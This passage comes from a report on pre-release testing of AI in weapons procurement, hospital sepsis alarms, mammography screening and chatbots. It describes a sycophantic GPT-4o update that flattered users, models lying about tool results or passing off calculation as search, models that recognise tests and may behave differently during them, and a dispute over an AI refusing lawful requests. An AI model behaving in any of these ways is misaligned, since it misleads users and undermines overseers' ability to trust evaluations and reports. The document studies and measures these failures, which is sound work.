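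Anthropic argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unreliable. It cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

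Anthropic worries that a model will attack when it should not, while the Pentagon worries that it will refuse when it should act. Both could be right, since the same model can misidentify targets and turn down lawful requests. Tests in realistic scenarios could measure how often a model makes each error, but neither side has published such rates for an autonomous weapon. The Patriot figures suggest it would be hard to show that wrong attacks are rare enough.

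The Pentagon can also fairly object that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out, particularly when Directive 3000.09 already requires tests. That objection is stronger if the department keeps those tests. Anthropic's refusal is a crude safeguard because a rival with no such limits can supply a model that is no more reliable.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one unlawful and found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law in that case did not require Anthropic to have a hostile motive, and the majority held that the question was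 "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

The appeals court found the Pentagon's fear of refusals reasonable but did not decide whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war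 activities". The department had used Claude in operations against Iran earlier in the year, even after the talks collapsed.

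## Hospitals: a sepsis alarm checked late and a cancer screening tool tested first

Randomised trials are the standard way to test a medical treatment before wide release, but hospitals often adopt software without one. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic sepsis model, an alarm for a deadly complication of infection, when researchers tested it independently and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. In Sweden, researchers ran a trial with more than 100,000 women and found that AI could safely take over part of the work of reading mammograms. The full results took almost five years, and by then the manufacturer had released a newer version of the software.

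### The sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals had it. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is easy to confuse with other conditions. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built a model to spot it sooner. Every 15 minutes the model uses data from a patient's record, such as vital signs, blood tests and drug orders, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

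Epic built its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. Before the release, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not review the model and no outside group tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

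The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 at Michigan.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

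Michigan's alerts went off at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases that an alarm catches, here 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set it off, here 6,128 out of 35,903, or 17%. Sepsis cases were rare, as enemy missiles were for Patriot, so only 12% of the alerts were correct. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Even if the model had caught 80% of cases with the same false alarm rate, three out of four alerts would have been wrong. Nurses and doctors who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

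A correct alert is also useful only if staff have not already spotted the problem. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics. The other 40%, nearly 700 people, had neither an alert nor timely treatment. So the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert.

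### Why the developer's figure was higher

Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. It counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary, and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. He also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

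The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, so the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this *label leakage*, and it can make a model look accurate without making it useful.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the timing of the sepsis model's scores affected its AUC in 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also removed scores from after the first sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of that fall is to be expected, since any model has less data early in a stay,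 but the hospitals wanted the model for early warning.

A model can also do worse because the patients are different. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of nine hospitals, which found that Epic's model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Patients at the same hospital can change too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Moving a sepsis model to a new hospital, or using it in the same hospital during a pandemic, is like moving a robotaxi to a new operating domain.

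Wong and colleagues needed only ten months of existing records to evaluate the model, with no trial or new patients. Any large hospital could have let the model calculate scores in the background for a few months, without showing them to staff, and compared them with what happened to the patients. The problems were discovered late because an available test had not been run, as at Knight Capital.

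### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company also said the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair point, because a few dozen extra checks may be worthwhile if they get one person treated sooner. Epic's argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

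Better evidence for the alarm came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to ordinary care with or without the alert. Patients with sepsis in the alert group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner and lived longer, according to Epic's Emily Barey, whom Siwicki interviewed in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the alerts on for everyone in the emergency department. The trial tested the alarm together with a team of pharmacists and doctors who responded to it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the software. The result suggests that a mediocre alarm can help if the hospital organises a good response. The trial also shows that one hospital system could test the alarm in a randomised trial without years of delay.

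Epic had started work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which agrees well with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found itself. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

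False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so one hospital can't simply copy another's setting. The 60% figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there.

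Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first published test of the new version at several outside health systems. It came more than three years after the version's release, when 731 hospitals were using it, and did not measure whether it saves lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to Epic.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. This catches more cancers than a single reading, but many countries are short of radiologists, and nearly all the images are normal. Studies of stored images had suggested that AI could pick out the few that need a second reading. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this on women attending routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women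 to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

The software, Transpara version 1.7, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked at the marks only after reading the image without them. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A person made every final decision. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

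The main danger was that a single reader would miss cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues therefore checked the results after the first 80,000 women and reported them in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The trial could have stopped if AI-supported screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against the usual 5. AI-supported screening found 6.1 per 1,000, and the trial continued.

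Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the results for the whole trial, apart from the cancers that appeared later:

| | With AI | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
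| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Nearly a third of the women called back in the AI group had cancer, whereas about an eighth of the original sepsis alerts at Michigan were right.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

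Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and a woman who has surgery for one of these is worse off. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 23 more *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. About half of the extra *in situ* cancers were high-grade, the more dangerous kind, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the women benefited.

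The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Their number should fall if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, stay the same if it finds only harmless ones, and rise if single readers miss dangerous ones.

Interval cancers are rare, at about 1.8 per 1,000 women in the group without AI. A trial with 10,000 women would have had about nine in each group, far too few for a useful comparison. Interval cancers also take time to appear, so the researchers had to wait two years after the last woman's screening, and then about six months for the cancer registry to be updated. Trials of AI tutors can finish in weeks because an exam can measure learning straight away.

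The final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a rate 12% lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed. But chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), like some other coverage, wrongly presents the 12% as an established reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls it nonsignificant.

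The sensitivity of screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if the extra ones are harmless. With 338 cancers found at screening, it would have reached 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the rest may be cancers that the next screening would have caught at a later stage, in which case finding them early probably helped. Others may be harmless. If the first explanation is right, the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings, which the researchers still have to check. The AI group also had fewer aggressive cancers appear in those two years, 43 against 59, an encouraging but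 uncertain difference. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

There is strong evidence that this method is about as safe as two readings and saves a lot of work, but weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous cancers. The evidence covers only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were mostly experienced.

### The price of a trial

The trial took four years and nine months from the first woman's screening to the final results. If AI really finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a national programme that screens a million women a year will find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waits to adopt AI. Some of the women with those cancers will be diagnosed later, when treatment is harder.

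But nobody knew in 2021 that AI would help. Earlier computer-aided detection software, which also marked suspicious spots on mammograms, had increased false alarms and costs. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it increased the detection of in situ cancers by 34% without finding more invasive ones. They conclude that using this older software in screening could not be justified.

Health services also had some evidence before the final results appeared. The safety check was public in 2023 and the cancer detection results in February 2025. Many Swedish regions had started using AI by the time the final results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A health service could reasonably have started using AI after the safety check, with close monitoring and the option of going back to two readings.

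Public and charitable funders paid for the trial, which ran within normal screening. The hospital's image system automatically assigned the women to groups, and only 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening declined to take part. Lång and colleagues estimate that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's reading time in the first 80,000 women. Nobody has yet published a full calculation of whether the savings cover the price of the software.

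The worst problem may be that the software changed. Transpara 2.1 came out in December 2024, more than a year before the final results for version 1.7. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The new version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figure was about 45% with both versions.

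The new version also gave the top score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had called back needlessly, compared with 25% for the old version. It lowered the score of 11 cancers that the old version had rated 10. Under the MASAI method, one radiologist instead of two would have read those images.

A comparison like this needs no new patients, and the MASAI researchers are storing their images to repeat it with later versions. It can reveal an update that is clearly worse, but not how radiologists will react to different scores and marks, or whether they will come to rely on them too much after several years. Finding that out requires monitoring the tool in use, which Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also called for when the final results came out.

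### What an American clearance requires

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 78% of them for radiology. Nearly all went through the *510(k)* procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not that patients do better with it. A device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

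*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the 510(k) procedure does not require a manufacturer to test a device on patients in advance. Accuracy on stored images can be enough. Each new device can also become the comparison for the next, so a device may be equivalent to one that nobody tested well either. This shortcut is sensible for a slightly different thermometer but riskier for software whose accuracy depends on which patients it is used on.

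*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found few AI devices that had been formally withdrawn from the market. Missing information about clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly linked to a higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls, because careful companies may both test more and build better software. A low number of withdrawals doesn't prove that devices are safe, because a device can perform badly without visibly breaking down, as the original sepsis model did when it missed most cases for years.

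The FDA has a procedure for updates that deals with part of the MASAI problem. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its first application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*). If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

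A maker of mammography software might, for example, plan to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals. The plan could allow release only if the new version finds at least as many cancers as the last one in a fixed set of images, with no more false alarms. The Norwegian comparison shows why the plan should set both limits in advance, since an update that flags more cancers may also flag more healthy women.

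This is a sensible compromise between requiring a new five-year trial for every version and requiring no check at all. Some people want a similar approval system for general AI models. But the company usually runs the tests itself, and the plan builds on the evidence behind the original clearance. If that evidence covered only accuracy on stored images, every approved update can meet its targets without anyone knowing whether the device helps patients.

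## A general chatbot: an update withdrawn and an attempt to predict failures before release

People use a general chatbot for homework, computer code, medical questions and marriage advice, so no single trial can cover it as the Swedish trial covered mammography software. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests and pleased the users who tried it. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered people and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI has since developed a method that replays real conversations with a new model before release to forecast how often it will misbehave. The forecasts are often close, but one behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, and the method can't measure very rare failures.

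### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to seek approval *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model endorsing harmful statements.

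By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, was much more detailed.

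When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, several *reward signals* score its answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

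A small change in how the signals are weighted can make training favour flattery. Suppose someone asks about a foolish business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer wins by 8 to 6. If user approval makes up 30% of the score, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8.

### What OpenAI's checks missed

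| Check before release | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly "off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

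A few experienced testers felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good metrics. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a form of staged release, but it was badly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. A larger trial would have produced the same reassuring result, only more precisely. The Turkish pupils who used an AI tutor were similarly poor judges of whether it had helped them.

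This happened mostly because OpenAI rushed, not because the risk couldn't be measured. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and outside researchers had been publishing tests for it since 2022. Because sycophancy is common, OpenAI would still have had to decide how much was too much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026 on one sycophancy benchmark and found that only 34% of their direct answers were free of it. But OpenAI could at least have compared the new version with the old one.

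After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance.

The withdrawal was fast compared with that of the original sepsis alarm, which stayed in hospitals for years. That supports the view that companies can release software quickly if they can take it back quickly. But the update reached many people before it was withdrawn. If only one in 100,000 of the chatbot's 500 million weekly users was close to a dangerous decision, such as giving up a necessary medicine, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed.

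### Narrow tests and unusual prompts

Adding a sycophancy test deals with sycophancy, but the next problem may be one that nobody has thought to test for. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. This made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer who relied on benchmarks would have had no reason to withhold the warm models.

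Test prompts also differ from what most people type. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but a model's score on them is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, compared failure rates on these prompts with those in real conversations. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such failures in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Neither model failed any of the prompts about extremism, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

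A model's safety test results also depend on the software around it, even when the questions are identical. Developers often test a model by itself, but many products place it inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it instructions, splits up its work or combines several answers. Gringras scored 60,112 responses from the six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate workers and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers.

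The 7.3-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how map-reduce affected the models' safety, because map-reduce also changed the format of some questions. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of the workers' instructions, and format strongly affects the score. One model that scored 90% on a bias benchmark with the answer options could score 99% on the same questions without them. Across the benchmarks where format made a clear difference, the gap was about 5 to 20 points, though part of it may come from the different ways of marking the two kinds of answer.

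Models react differently to the scaffold, so developers should test the whole product that people will use instead of subtracting a fixed number of points from the model's score. With map-reduce, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy benchmark, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, so the study should be repeated independently, although the overall drop with map-reduce remained when the analysis left that model out.

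### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions the scandal as an example of how companies can manipulate benchmarks. Language models can also behave differently during tests without anyone planning it, because many tests are easy to recognise.

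Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, though a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In two groups of alignment tests, references to being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

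The distortion can be large. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but otherwise does so in 10% of cases. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

Models seem to have become more aware that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recalls an early model that remarked on a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The signs were much stronger in o3, a later OpenAI model, and some training meant to improve its alignment at least doubled them. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that this awareness complicated its results. According to Anthropic's safety report, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post, Apollo found no extreme misalignment when it examined an early version of Claude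 Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but drew few conclusions from the result because the model spoke so often about being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid all three problems by testing new models on conversations that people had already had. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
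2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix the list and the instructions for an AI grader, count how often each behaviour occurs, and freeze the counts as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The last step makes it possible to check the forecast, which is rarely possible with a benchmark score. The replayed conversations are also hard for the model to distinguish from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

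The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about its tools' results. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

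### How good the forecasts were

A developer replacing an old model with a new one first wants to know which problems will get worse. The researchers could compare the simulation with the hard prompts for nine kinds of harmful content. Over three model changes, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

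Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the two methods disagreed in five of them, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the prompts could not predict the direction of change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

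The forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
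| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a useful warning, because the rate more than tripled. But across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. It came closer for 11 behaviours and did worse for nine. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better, coming closer in 8 cases out of 11, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much.

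The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT service. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, and say they have since corrected the main difference they suspected.

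The error for emotional reliance is smaller but more worrying, since this behaviour is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. The forecast implied a slight improvement, but the rate rose two and a half times.

The results above use forecasts that the team filed on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also include some corrections to the figures for the other methods. The team had filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. Those first forecasts did not clearly beat the hard prompts. If the two methods were equally good, a lead as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

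Outsiders cannot repeat the full study because OpenAI holds the conversations, just as Waymo holds its mileage data. The team therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could use it to notice a large increase, but not a small one. OpenAI now uses the method for real releases, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 has a section of these forecasts.

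### What a threshold of 0.003% can detect

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's conversations at a rate of about 0.003% (3 in 100,000) or more. By the rule of three, an auditor needs at least 3 ÷ 0.00003, or 100,000, conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at that rate.

A single case is easy to overlook, so the study required ten. It used about 700,000 real conversations from after the release. In a sample of that size, a behaviour at the threshold would appear 20 times on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. This conclusion assumes that the automated auditor detects anything that occurs ten times. The evidence for that is one success, in which the auditor detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 that the team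 ran after the model's release.

Behaviours below the threshold can still affect many people:

| Failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

OpenAI says its simulation could measure failures only down to a rate of one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. People worldwide have more than a billion conversations with chatbots a week, so such a failure would happen more than 100 times a week. That would be harmless if the failure were a clumsy calculation, but a disaster if it were advice that led someone to suicide.

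### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A chatbot's answers vary, so a question that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the thousandth. Asking each question many times is one way to learn about these rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of bad answers the question's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

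They found that the riskiest question in a sample gets worse in a regular way as the sample grows. If p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest question among n, then roughly

−ln p = C/n^k

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. The researchers estimate them from the ten riskiest questions in a small test and then calculate p for a much larger n.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 100. If p is the probability of a dangerous answer, −ln p has halved from 9.2 to 4.6 as the sample grew tenfold. If it keeps halving at that rate, it should be 2.3 for the riskiest of 10,000 questions, which would then get a dangerous answer one time in ten. The riskiest of 100,000 should get one about a third of the time. A developer who asked the first 1,000 questions once each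 might easily have seen no dangerous answers.

Many small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1-in-50,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of the questions to predict the worst result among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give false reassurance, and the method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

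A tenfold error is large, but a developer can still use the forecast to tell whether to expect no cases or thousands. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, and left out other wordings of the same instructions. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Predicting behavior across a billion real questions from a test of 1,000 requires a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far.

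Later work reduces the computation needed for the underlying measurements. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. If the steering makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates of rare answers in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

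### New uses, long tasks and deliberate misuse

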